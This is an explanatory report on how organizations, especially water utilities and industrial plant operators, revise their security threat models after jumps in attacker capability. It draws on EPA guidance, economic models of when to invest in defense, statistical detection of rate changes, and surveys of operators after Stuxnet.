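# How organizations update security threat models after a jump in attacker capability

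## Threat models, capability jumps and three kinds of delay

A threat model is the set of assumptions an organization makes about who its attackers are, what they want, what they can do and how they might get in. Organizations rely on these assumptions, written down or not, when they choose what to protect and how much to spend on protecting it. The assumptions become outdated when attackers gain new abilities, and until someone notices, the organization keeps defending itself against what attackers could do before.

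Grofsky (2025), in a doctoral study of threat-modeling software, traces written threat modeling to the US Defense Department in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He considers it to have become systematic with Microsoft's STRIDE, a 1999 checklist of six types of threat. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) uses four simpler questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well. In practice the work remains fairly informal. Grofsky cites research describing improvised whiteboard sessions whose quality depends on who attends, and a 2023 survey in which only 10% of IT leaders felt confident that their threat modeling covered most of their applications.

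### A water utility's assumptions

Suppose a utility supplies drinking water to a town of 40,000 people. Its threat model starts with what it has to protect. *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2024), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists the assets to consider, including reservoirs, treatment works, pipes, stored chemicals, billing systems and the industrial control system, which is the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

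Next, the utility identifies its likely attackers. EPA suggests terrorists, criminals, hostile customers, contractors and employees. A utility doing this in 2026 would have reason to add a foreign state, because that April EPA (2026), the FBI and two other federal agencies jointly warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting, and in some cases disrupting, control equipment at American water systems. WaterISAC (2025), the water sector's center for sharing security information, describes how attackers can get in through weak passwords on control equipment, deceptive emails to staff, unsecured remote access and poor separation between office and plant networks.

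The utility then has to judge attackers' skill, which is harder. It might assume that criminals can trick a clerk and infect the billing computers with ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals data so the attacker can demand payment) but know nothing about pumps. It might assume that only a foreign state could tamper with the treatment process, and that no foreign state cares about a town this size. Finally, it assumes that some things are beyond any attacker, such as crossing from the office network to the plant network or preventing the staff from running the pumps by hand.

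Assumptions of this last type do the most damage when they fail, because an organization spends nothing on defending against what it has ruled out. They may also reflect what is too hard to defend against rather than what attackers are unable to do. In 2003 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, adopted a threat model that gives the attacker almost complete control of the line between two computers but assumes that the computers have not been compromised. The IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* quotes the reason, which was that defending against a compromised computer at either end is extraordinarily difficult.

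EPA's guidance also puts numbers on the exercise, with a formula from the water industry's own standard:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat here is the probability that someone attempts the attack within a year, which analysts estimate from an adversary's intent and capability. Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt does the expected harm, and consequence is the size of that harm. EPA suggests a starting value for each type of threat. For an armed assault on a utility, it is between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year. For a cyberattack, it is 1, because EPA expects every utility to face at least one attempt a year.

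### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Outside EPA's formula, security specialists use "vulnerability" more narrowly, to mean a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. The software's maker writes the patch, but each organization that runs the software has to install it. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so an organization that has not installed it can be at greater risk in the weeks after its release than in the months before.

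A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has a patch for it. Because no patch exists yet, defenders have to rely on other measures, such as separating networks or watching for odd behavior. For vulnerabilities that are already public, the important quantity is time to exploit, the interval between public disclosure and the first known use in an attack.

### Assumptions outside the document

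A team can revise a written threat model in an afternoon, but often does not. *Auspex* (2025), a paper on an AI tool that drafts threat models, notes that organizations typically do threat modeling once, while they design a system, and that a model goes out of date without regular updates. Even a careful revision does not update the same assumptions where they appear elsewhere.

One of them is the patch schedule. A company that installs patches once a month has assumed that attackers usually need more than a month to turn a public flaw into a working attack, even if nobody there has said so. On June 10, 2026, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), changed this assumption for federal civilian agencies with a binding operational directive, an order they must follow. The directive builds on a 2021 order about the flaws that CISA lists in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)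 catalog once it knows that attackers have used them. According to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026), the most dangerous flaws now have a three-day deadline, and one criterion is whether attackers can automate the attack. CISA said it made the change because AI services can help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities.

Assumptions in technical standards last much longer. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines four security levels for industrial control systems, each with safeguards matched to the strength of a potential attacker. PERA's reference page *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* describes level 2 as protection against a deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 4 is for an attacker with sophisticated means, extended resources, specialist knowledge of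 control systems and high motivation. A plant owner who builds to level 2 is in effect assuming that no specialist will attack, and that assumption stays built into control equipment that can remain in service for many years.

Budgets also reflect assumptions about threats, though less obviously. Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Community water system risk and resilience* (2023), authorized grants in 2020 and 2021 for utilities to strengthen their defenses. Utilities could spend the money on fences, tamper-proof manhole covers or better computer systems, but not on personnel, monitoring or maintenance. That restriction arguably suits an unchanging threat that one good purchase can counter, but it is a poor fit for one that requires someone to install patches every week. Insurers' application forms reflect assumptions too. A question about offline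 backups makes sense only if the insurer expects attackers to destroy the copies a company keeps on its own network.

### Three capability jumps

A capability jump is a sudden rise in what attackers can do, or in how many attackers can do it, that makes an existing threat model wrong. The same event may therefore be a capability jump for a small utility but not for an intelligence agency whose threat model already accounted for it.

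Sometimes a new kind of attack becomes possible. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant through their control system. Plant operators who had thought of cyberattacks as a problem for office computers now had a public example of software breaking machinery.

An attack capability can also stay secret for years and then spread. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA), and in May the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to infect computers around the world. The techniques were not new to the NSA, but within weeks their release had narrowed the gap between the abilities of states and those of ordinary criminals.

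A capability jump can also happen when a familiar crime becomes cheap and organized. Ransomware dates back to 1989, but from about 2019 gangs increasingly ran it as a business, with developers renting their software to partners for a share of the ransom. In May 2021, an attack by one such gang led the operator of a major US fuel pipeline to shut it down. The assumption that failed here was about motive, since a small utility could once suppose, with some reason, that it was not worth an attacker's time. At a February 2026 briefing, an EPA official reported a continued increase in the targeting of small and medium utilities, according to Water Online's *EPA Threat Briefing Highlights Expanding Cyber, Physical, And AI Risks* (2026).

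The delay in responding is harder to measure for ransomware than for Stuxnet or the NSA leak. Those two have public dates, but ransomware grew gradually, so any starting year is open to dispute.

### Recognition, decision and implementation

The usual way of dividing such delays comes from economics. In 1948 Milton Friedman divided the delay in a government's response to an economic disturbance into three lags: from the need for action to recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. The same division works for security if the third lag is changed.

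Recognition lag is the time between the first available evidence of a jump and an organization's acceptance that its assumptions are wrong. The start usually leaves a public trace, such as a researcher's report, a leak or an official warning. The end is internal, so outsiders can only infer it from survey answers, meeting minutes that an inquiry later collects, or a changed figure in official guidance. Years without incidents prolong the lag, although Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that such a record is hardly evidence of good security, since it may only mean that no attacker has looked yet.

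Decision lag is the time from that acceptance to a new rule, budget or plan. It is the easiest delay to date, because rules and budgets carry dates. It can also be very long. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft of *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), closed the comment period in April 2016, and was still planning to finalize the guide in January 2025.

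Implementation lag is the time between a decision and the resulting changes to systems and practices. Researchers can find evidence of it in audits and sometimes by scanning machines from outside. Friedman's third lag lasted until the action had its effects. The security equivalent would end when attacks begin to fail, which is much harder to observe than the installation of a patch.

Two of Friedman's points also apply to security. He noted that recognition lag could in theory be negative, if forecasters were good enough for governments to act before the need arose, but he doubted that they were. He also argued that automatic responses are delayed less than ones that need a new decision each time. A standing rule that sets a deadline for fixing every flaw of a certain type is automatic in this sense. But the rule is itself based on a threat model, and somebody has to recognize when that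 model is out of date.

EPA's figures for cyberattacks show these lags. In August 2019 EPA set the default yearly likelihood of an attack at 0.3 for a utility's business systems and 0.1 for its control systems. The 2021 edition of *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* explains that EPA raised both to 1.0 in February 2021 because reported attacks on infrastructure had increased. Suppose a utility puts the chance that an attack on its control system succeeds at 5% and the damage at $2 million. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year with the 2019 figure and $100,000 with the 2021 figure. A safeguard that costs $40,000 a year and halves the chance of success therefore looks worth buying only with the 2021 figure.

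Utilities that serve 100,000 people or more had to certify their first assessments by March 31, 2020, under the old figure, and their next review was not due until March 31, 2025. They could lawfully have kept the old figure for four years after EPA abandoned it. The town of 40,000 had until June 30, 2021, late enough to use the new figure, and on EPA's current timetable its review was due on June 30, 2026. These dates were only deadlines, because any utility could revise earlier or choose its own figure. The change from 0.1 to 1.0 does not mean that attacks rose tenfold, because EPA was also bringing its guidance into line with a revised industry standard. EPA also derives its defaults from publicly reported incidents, so a new attacker capability affects the figures only after attackers have used it on someone who reported it.

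### What outsiders can see

The public cannot find out whether any particular utility revised its assessment. The certificate that a utility sends to EPA contains only its identity, the date and a statement that it conducted, reviewed or revised the assessment. The utility keeps the assessment itself, and EPA advises utilities to protect it from disclosure. Private firms also disclose little about their threat models. Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that software makers should publish theirs, and answer the objection that this would help attackers, but they found little more than a dozen published examples, mostly for individual products and technical standards. They add that many providers have no explicit or documented threat model.

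Research on how organizations change their assumptions therefore depends on proxies, and each type of evidence has its own.

| Evidence | What stands in for the threat model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theory | Beliefs about attack that the theorist assigns to an imaginary defender | No real organization supplied them |
| Surveys | What managers and engineers report that they believe or have changed | People may overstate their readiness |
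| Official investigations | Records and testimony collected after an attack | They mostly cover organizations that failed |
| Company accounts | What a firm discloses about rebuilding its defenses | The firm chooses what to disclose |
| Patch measurements | Survival curves: the share of vulnerable systems still unpatched after each number of days | Slow patching has causes other than belief |
| Insurance terms | Prices, exclusions and the safeguards insurers demand | Competition between insurers also moves them |
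| Binding rules | Dates, deadlines and the reasons regulators give | They set a minimum and follow political timetables |
| AI tests and incident reports | What attackers can now do | They date the evidence of a jump, but not anyone's acceptance of it |

Patch measurements don't show why a machine is still unpatched, which is easy to overlook because the numbers are so precise. A researcher scanning the Internet gets the same result for a hospital that dismissed the warning and for one that believed it on the first day but had nobody free to install the patch.

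## Formal models of when it pays to wait for an attack

Economists and computer scientists have shown that, under certain conditions, waiting for an attack before spending on defense costs an organization less than protecting everything in advance. Organizations may also wait out of carelessness, and these models help to identify when a delay is a mistake, meaning that acting earlier would have cost less than the losses it prevented.

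Much of this work builds on a 2002 model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland. The model starts from the same product as EPA's formula. Security spending lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, so a firm should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. For the two forms of this decline that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A firm that expects to lose $1 million should spend at most about $368,000 on additional protection. But the model covers a single decision, and Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues point out in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) that it cannot address when to invest.

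### Security spending as an option

In 2003 Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn added the choice of when to buy. They treated a security purchase as an option, meaning the firm has the right but no obligation to buy, and keeping that right open can be worth money. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, restates the original example.

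A company can spend the last $1 million of its security budget on consultants. The fee is nonrefundable and is the same for a full year or part of one. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability. If the company hires them at once, it saves an expected $1.44 million over the year, for an expected net gain of $440,000. After one month, the company will know which figure is right. If it waits until then, it will hire the consultants only if the figure is $200,000, for a net gain of 11 × $200,000 − $1,000,000 = $1.2 million. Otherwise it spends nothing. The expected gain from waiting is half of $1.2 million, or $600,000, so the option to wait is worth $600,000 − $440,000 = $160,000.

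That figure combines an expected saving and an expected loss. By waiting, the company avoids an even chance of wasting $520,000 on unneeded consultants, an expected saving of $260,000. It also takes on an even chance of losing $200,000 in the first month, an expected loss of $100,000. Each further month of uncertainty reduces the expected gain by another $100,000, so with these numbers waiting is better only if the company learns the true figure within about 2.6 months.

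Information from other firms reduces the value of waiting. Gordon and colleagues suppose that the company joins a group whose members tell each other about their breaches, and that this gives it a signal of whether its losses will be high or low that is right 85% of the time. The best policy is then to hire at once if the signal points to high losses and wait a month if it points to low ones. The expected gain is $646,000, which is $46,000 more than from waiting regardless of the signal. The policy beats always waiting only if the signal is right more than 72% of the time.

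The example works only if the offer stays open at the same price, one month's losses reveal the losses for the rest of the year, and the company can afford that month's losses. In the example, the chief security officer, who has to answer for any breach, wants to hire the consultants immediately, while the chief financial officer has good reason to refuse. In his testimony to a US House subcommittee, *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) said that it is often best to defer some security investments because their benefits are so hard to estimate, but that the difficulty was no excuse for not estimating them.

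### Letting attackers reveal the weak point

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender that knows roughly what each attack would cost the attacker but not which one the attacker will use. The defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each of which it can block with a separate defense at a known price. It estimates that the easiest attack would cost the attacker $15,000 and that each successive one would cost $1,000 more, but these estimates may be wrong. The attacker knows the true costs. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that is still unblocked, if it is profitable, and the defender loses $25,000.

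Böhme and Moore compare a defender who has to buy every defense at the start with one who can add more after each round.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance to buy: defenses bought | One chance to buy: rounds with an attack | Can add later: defenses bought at the start | Can add later: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
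| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty level of 1, a defender that can add defenses later buys fewer at the start and suffers more attacks than one that has only one chance to buy them. Yet its return on security spending is higher, at 52.8% compared with 31.2%, because attacks show it where to spend. At higher levels of uncertainty, a defender with only one chance knows too little about what to protect and buys no defenses, while one that can react still finds it worthwhile to defend.

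Payment cards in the UK show the same pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks expected. But fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card much faster than the banks foresaw. Many banks then began issuing devices to verify PINs for online purchases.

In Böhme and Moore's model, a large upfront cost is a reason to buy more defenses early when uncertainty is moderate, whereas in the option model an unrecoverable cost is a reason to wait. Their model also counts only the defender's own losses, so a policy that suits the firm can still be bad for its customers and for other firms. This is a serious limitation in practice because the executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little, if any, thought to these outside costs. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include security work during software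 design, which reduces the defender's uncertainty before any attack.

### Learning from a sequence of attacks

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes the strongest mathematical case for reacting. It represents an organization's systems as a network of points joined by links. For example, a point might be a compromised web server, and a link might be a way to get from that server to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the links. Spending more on a link makes it more expensive for an attacker to use, but no amount closes it completely. In each round, the defender sets its allocation, the attacker sees the allocation and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which links the attacker used.

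The defender starts out knowing nothing about the network. After each attack it moves some of the budget toward the links on the attacker's path, favoring those that are easier to defend. Barth and colleagues prove that this simple rule does almost as well over time as the best fixed allocation, even if the fixed allocation comes from someone who knew the entire network in advance. With E for the number of links, T for the number of rounds and k for the average difficulty term (the mean of 1 divided by each link's exposure to attack), the guarantee is:

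Average attacker profit against the reactive defender − average attacker profit against the best fixed defense ≤ B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + k) / T

The left side is the defender's regret, or what it loses per round by learning from attacks instead of knowing the best fixed plan from the start. The right side shrinks toward zero as attacks accumulate. For a network with 50 links and k = 1, regret is at most 81% of the budget after 12 attacks, 19% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. These are worst-case limits, and actual regret may be much smaller, but they suggest that the guarantee is more useful to a bank that fights off fraud every day than to a water utility that sees one serious intrusion in a decade.

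A reactive defender can even do better than a planner who has misjudged the attacker. Suppose ten targets are equally exposed and only one holds anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one will spread the budget evenly, and the attacker will earn ten times the return they would have earned against a well-informed planner. The reactive defender finds the valuable target by watching where the attacks go.

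Barth and colleagues distinguish this from chasing the latest incident. They describe a company with a web server and a more valuable database behind it, where the best defense splits the budget equally and the attacker can do no better than break even. If the company responded to a database theft by moving its whole budget to the database, the attacker could take the web server at no cost. If it moved everything to the web server instead, an attack on the database would return five times what it cost. They advise taking all past attacks into account, with less weight on older ones, and not overreacting to the most recent.

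The proof assumes that the defender can survive any single attack, move its budget without penalty, detect attacks, and work out afterward what path they took. In effect, the defender recognizes each attack, decides how to respond, and implements the response before the next one.

### What a capability jump does to the assumptions

All three models require the defender to survive an attack, because it can learn from one only if it is still operating afterward. In Böhme and Moore's example each attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, and the worst month in the option example costs $200,000. Barth and colleagues say that reactive defense is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, since there is no "next round" in which to apply the lesson. Card fraud is usually survivable. Software that damages centrifuges, as Stuxnet did, may not be, and an organization that used to face bounded losses might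 not notice that its losses are no longer bounded.

Attacks also have to arrive fairly evenly if one month's experience is to say much about the next. Callegaro and colleagues drop this assumption. They argue that attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a vulnerability or while malware spreads between connected systems, and they use a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Each attack raises the rate of attacks by an amount β, and the increase fades at a speed ξ. If α is the rate to which attacks would settle without this effect, the long-run average rate is:

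α × ξ / (ξ − β)

One illustration uses α = 27, ξ = 15 and β = 9, which gives 67.5 attacks per unit of time instead of 27. If the unit is a year, the expected effect of a burst falls by half about every six weeks, so a company that takes six months to respond will spend its money when the burst is almost over. In the numerical results, a policy that adjusts spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than a fixed plan or one that assumes independent attacks. The model leaves out the possibility that losses may also be larger during a burst. A capability jump differs from a burst because it raises the underlying rate α, and that increase doesn't fade.

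Few organizations can move budgets as quickly as these models require. Barth and colleagues consider a manager who reassigns staff from firewalls to databases, which can take days, but replacing the control equipment in a treatment plant can take years.

The last assumption is that past attacks resemble future ones. The option example depends on this because the first month reveals the other eleven, and the weakest-link model depends on it because the cost of each attack stays the same while the defender learns it. A jump can suddenly make the 20th-cheapest attack the cheapest. The regret bound still holds after a jump, because it applies to any sequence of attacks, but it guarantees less. If the best allocation before the jump is a poor one afterward, no single fixed allocation will have been good over the whole period, so matching the best one means little. Barth and colleagues say that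 their results also extend to comparisons with a planner who revises the defense a fixed number of times, which would be a more demanding standard.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extends Gordon and Loeb's model with an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than in the original model.

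### What each month of delay costs

A simple example shows how much the three lags can cost. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that a company suffers 2 successful attacks a year at a loss of $50,000 each. A capability jump then raises the rate to 8 a year, and it stays there until the company has new defenses in place, which bring it back to 2. The excess loss is:

Excess loss = rise in rate × loss per attack × total lag

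If the company takes 12 months to recognize the jump, 3 months to decide and 9 months to install the new defenses, the total lag is two years and the excess loss is 6 × $50,000 × 2 = $600,000.

| Change | Total lag | Excess loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | $600,000 | – |
| Recognition cut from 12 months to 6 | 18 months | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Decision cut from 3 months to 1.5 | 22.5 months | $562,500 | $37,500 |
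| Implementation cut from 9 months to 4.5 | 19.5 months | $487,500 | $112,500 |

A month of delay costs $25,000 in every lag, so the company should shorten the lag it can cut most cheaply, even if another lag is longer. An emergency budget that saves six weeks of meetings is worth $37,500. If it costs almost nothing to set up, it may be a better first step than a $200,000 monitoring system that halves the recognition lag.

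The formula overstates the loss if protection arrives gradually. If the company secures its systems at a steady pace over the nine months, the average system waits only four and a half months, and the excess loss during implementation falls by half to $112,500. This is one reason researchers measure how patching proceeds and not just when it ends.

This estimate understates the loss if an attack can be much worse than usual. If each attack has a 1% chance of costing $10 million instead of $50,000, the expected loss per attack is about $150,000, and the two-year delay costs about $1.8 million. The chance of at least one $10 million attack in those two years also rises, from 4% at the old rate to 15% at the new one. If a $10 million loss would put the company out of business, what the company learns by waiting can't make up for it.

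### How many incidents justify believing in a jump

Recognizing a jump in attacker capability is hard because a few bad months can happen by chance. In *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem*, Bayraktar, Dayanik and Karatzas (2006) model events that arrive independently at a known average rate until the rate changes at an unknown moment. An observer who sees only the events has to choose when to raise the alarm, minimizing the probability of a false alarm plus a penalty for each unit of delay after the change. Earlier solutions assumed that the observer knew the new rate. Their model allows it to be uncertain, which is closer to the position of a company facing a new kind of attacker.

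The simpler version, with both rates known, is enough for the example. To compare a rate of 8 attacks a year with a rate of 2, the company multiplies its odds that a jump has happened by 4 for every incident and by about 0.61 for every month that passes. One incident followed by nearly three quiet months leaves the odds where they started. If the company starts with a 10% belief that a jump has already happened, three months of observation change that belief as follows.

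| Incidents in three months | Probability of a jump |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 96% |

Suppose new protection costs $120,000 for a year, with no refund, and removes the excess of $300,000 a year if the jump is real. Buying it pays if the probability of a jump is above 40%, because 40% of $300,000 is $120,000. The company should buy it after three incidents in a quarter, but not after two.

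A more nervous company might act after two incidents in a quarter. If no jump has happened, it will see two or more in about 9% of quarters, so it will pay for a false alarm roughly once every three years, compared with about once in 17 years for a company that waits for three. When the jump is real, the nervous company raises the alarm after about five months on average instead of nine, which prevents roughly $105,000 in losses. If real jumps also come about every three years, it saves $105,000 about as often as it wastes $120,000 on a false alarm. In this example, waiting for three incidents is slightly better, and it is much better if jumps are rarer.

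Bursts of incidents make false alarms more likely. If the three incidents all come from one criminal campaign, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and the probability of a jump is closer to 9% than to 61%.

The starting estimate matters just as much. A company that began at 1% would need five incidents in the quarter before acting. One that had raised its estimate to 50% after reading a credible public warning would need only one, which would bring the probability to 47%. A warning can therefore reduce the number of incidents a company has to suffer before it acts.

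### Rare events and near misses

When a kind of attack is rare, a company can't rely on counting its own incidents. Suppose destructive attacks on a type of plant rise from 0.02 to 0.08 per plant per year. The rate has quadrupled, as in the example above, but a plant would still go an average of 12.5 years after the jump before its first attack. Its managers have to learn from other plants or from failed attacks.

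In theory, a defender can learn as much about the attacker from a failed attack as from a successful one. Callegaro and colleagues note that in their model an attack's outcome has no bearing on when the next one will come, so the defender needs only the timing. Barth and colleagues likewise don't distinguish between successful and failed attacks. If the company in the example stops three of every four attempts, a jump that raises successful attacks from 2 a year to 8 will raise attempts from 8 to 32. By counting attempts, the company could become confident of a jump about four times as quickly. Cutting the recognition lag from 12 months to 3 would save it $225,000.

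A near miss is easy to misread, however, because it shows both that the defense held and that the attacker came close. Evidence suggests that companies usually change their security spending only after actual damage. Gordon and colleagues studied four firms with well-publicized breaches, Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and found that firms raise their security investment immediately and significantly after a major breach. Before a breach, they disclose very little about their security risks, and most of that is boilerplate.

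Gordon and colleagues regard the increases as consistent with a wait-and-see approach. They are also consistent with firms not having thought about the problem, and four firms chosen because something went wrong cannot show which explanation is right. A firm that is deliberately waiting should have money in reserve, a way of noticing that the threat has changed and a plan for what to buy. Target had at least some of this. It had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in security over several years, and after discovering its breach in December 2013 it brought forward a roughly $100 million investment in chip cards that it had already planned. But it joined the financial industry's information-sharing group only after the breach, so it had gone without warnings that might have led it to invest sooner.

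## What plant operators reported after Stuxnet

The four companies that Gordon and colleagues studied raised their security spending after breaches of their own systems. Stuxnet, by contrast, wrecked machinery at one plant in Iran, and operators of power stations, pipelines and waterworks elsewhere had to decide what that damage meant for their own defenses.

Sergey Ulasen, of the antivirus firm VirusBlokAda, described Stuxnet on a security forum on July 12, 2010. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it reached about 100,000 machines worldwide. Nearly all of them were unharmed because it altered controllers' instructions only where it found the particular Siemens control equipment and settings that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Press reports attribute it to the United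 States and Israel and trace the project back to 2006.

### The assumptions that failed

Many plant engineers relied on an air gap, meaning that nothing connected the control network to the outside world. Natanz had one, and Stuxnet crossed it on USB sticks. Other plants often had no real gap. ASIS International's *Yet Another Cyber Wake Up Call* (2010) cites a survey, published a few months before Stuxnet was discovered, in which 77% of control-system operators said their systems were connected to the Internet or to a network using its protocols. Eric Byres, an executive at a firm that sells control-system security, told Automation World (*The Stuxnet Effect on Cyber Security*) that government teams had found an average of 11 links between control and business networks at the sites they examined. Staff at a Texas refinery gave him a diagram meant to show every connection, and he found 17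 more.

Stuxnet also got past the Windows check on who wrote a program. Software makers sign their code using a digital certificate, and Windows trusts code with a valid signature. Stuxnet's makers signed parts of it with certificates they had no right to use, so a plant that allowed only signed software would have let those parts in.

Operators also took comfort in obscurity. Industrial controllers use specialized languages and equipment, and operators could suppose that few outsiders understood them. In 2000, a contractor's former employee in Queensland, Australia, used equipment taken from the employer to tamper with a sewage control system and spilled raw sewage. Because the attacker was an insider, the case did little to weaken the belief that outsiders couldn't do the same. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, had learned the layout of a secret plant. Even after Stuxnet, experts consulted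 for ENISA's *Protecting Industrial Control Systems*, a study by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, complained that some operators and manufacturers still considered obscurity a valid defense.

The last assumption was that an operator's screen shows what the machinery is doing. Symantec, another antivirus firm, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee in November 2010 that Stuxnet hid its changes from the people running the equipment. Operators at Natanz saw normal readings while the centrifuges were failing. If a plant counts on its staff as the last safeguard, like the water utility that expects to run its pumps by hand in an emergency, they may not take over because they see nothing wrong.

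### The McAfee and CSIS survey

The best-known evidence on how operators reacted is an April 2011 report, *In the Dark: Crucial Industries Confront Cyberattacks*. The security company McAfee sponsored it and researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote it, as Jared Serbu reported for Federal News Radio. The polling firm Vanson Bourne did the fieldwork, according to Silicon UK, surveying 200 executives in charge of IT security at power, oil, gas and water companies in 14 countries. Rashid (2011), in *Cyber-Attacks Targeting Power, Gas Utilities on the Rise*, dates the electronic questionnaire to the last quarter of 2010, about three to six months after Ulasen's post.

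By then 57% of the respondents had launched special security audits because of Stuxnet, according to *Under cyber attack* (2012), a trade-magazine analysis. In the United States the share was 32%, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *Is Stuxnet Dead?* (2012). Ordering an audit is about the best sign a questionnaire can give that the recognition lag has ended, because a company that orders one has at least accepted that its assumptions need checking. By that measure, the lag lasted less than six months for more than half of the operators, and American operators were slower. The American figure may rest on very few people, though. If the 200 executives were split evenly over 14 countries, there would be about 14 from each, and 32% of 14 is four or five.

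Accounts of the survey also disagree about how many companies found Stuxnet. All give the figure of 40%, but Serbu applies it to all the firms surveyed, which would mean 80 firms found it. PI Process Instrumentation applies it only to firms that carried out an audit, which would mean 46 firms, or 23% of the sample. Security Debrief applies it to the control systems tested. The first reading fits best with the AFP story *Infrastructure cyberattack fears on the rise* (Lefkow, 2011), which reported that nearly half of the electricity executives had found the worm. If only 23% of the whole sample had found it, the other industries would have had to report very few cases. Finding Stuxnet meant that a computer was infected, but the worm left equipment alone unless it matched Natanz. A company could therefore remove the worm and conclude that its defenses had held, when the worm was not designed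 to damage that company's equipment.

The survey's more telling result came from asking companies which of 29 security technologies they used, a question it had also asked the year before. Stewart Baker, who led the study, said the researchers avoided asking companies whether they were doing more about security "because everybody says yes." The change in use differed by industry. SC Media's *Despite threats, security not enough of priority at utilities* gives the figures for energy and water, and Rashid gives those for oil and gas.

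| Industry | Share of listed measures in use, previous year | Share in use after Stuxnet | Rough equivalent in measures per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 50% | 51% | 14.5 to 14.8 |
| Oil and gas | 45% | 48% | 13.1 to 13.9 |
| Water and sewage | 38% | 46% | 11.0 to 13.3 |

In energy, this amounts to roughly one company in three adding a single measure. Water companies added more than two each, although they started from the lowest level. Only 25% of all respondents had tools to monitor network activity and 36% had tools to spot unusual behavior, the tools most likely to catch a worm with a valid signature. Defence IQ's *In the Dark* concluded that the professionals "report that the threat has accelerated – but the response has not."

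Three to six months is a short time to buy and install anything at a power station, so even companies that responded promptly would have shown roughly the same small change. The questionnaire could show that companies had not yet finished, but not whether they had chosen a new system and were waiting for delivery or had not decided on anything.

### What the executives expected

Lefkow reports that 40% of the executives in the survey expected a major attack within a year, meaning one that badly disrupted services for a day or more, injured or killed someone, or put a company out of business. Two-fifths of the executives in the first McAfee and CSIS survey had also expected a major incident in their sector within a year. That survey used almost the same definition and was published in January 2010, before anyone outside the operation knew of Stuxnet (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2010).

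The stated forecast did not change after the first public example of software destroying industrial machinery. The executives may have already accepted the threat, in which case Stuxnet was hardly a capability jump for them. Or "major attack within a year" may have expressed general worry rather than a forecast that anyone used. The second explanation seems more likely, because companies that truly put the chance of an attack at about even would have added more than a third of a measure on average.

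Neither survey can support fine comparisons. With a random sample of 200, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and these were not random samples. Control-system consultant Dale Peterson's *Observations from the McAfee Crossfire Report* (2010) quotes the first survey's description of itself as a "rough measure of executive opinion." That survey covered 600 executives in seven sectors, while the second covered 200 in the four that depend most on industrial control systems, so part of any difference between the two years may come from who answered.

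In the first survey, about half of the executives said they had never faced a large denial-of-service attack (one that overwhelms a server with traffic) or a network intrusion. A year later, 80% said they had faced a large denial-of-service attack and 85% a network intrusion. Reports to ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for control systems, also rose, from 41 confirmed attacks in 2010 to 198 in 2011, according to Trend Micro's *DHS Report Confirms Spike In Critical Infrastructure Cyberattacks*. But the team had to make site visits in eight cases in 2010 and seven in 2011. If attacks had become nearly five times as common and no milder, site visits should have risen too. Much of the increase probably came from operators noticing and reporting more of the attacks they faced, which is itself a response to Stuxnet, rather than from the rise in attacks that the executives described.

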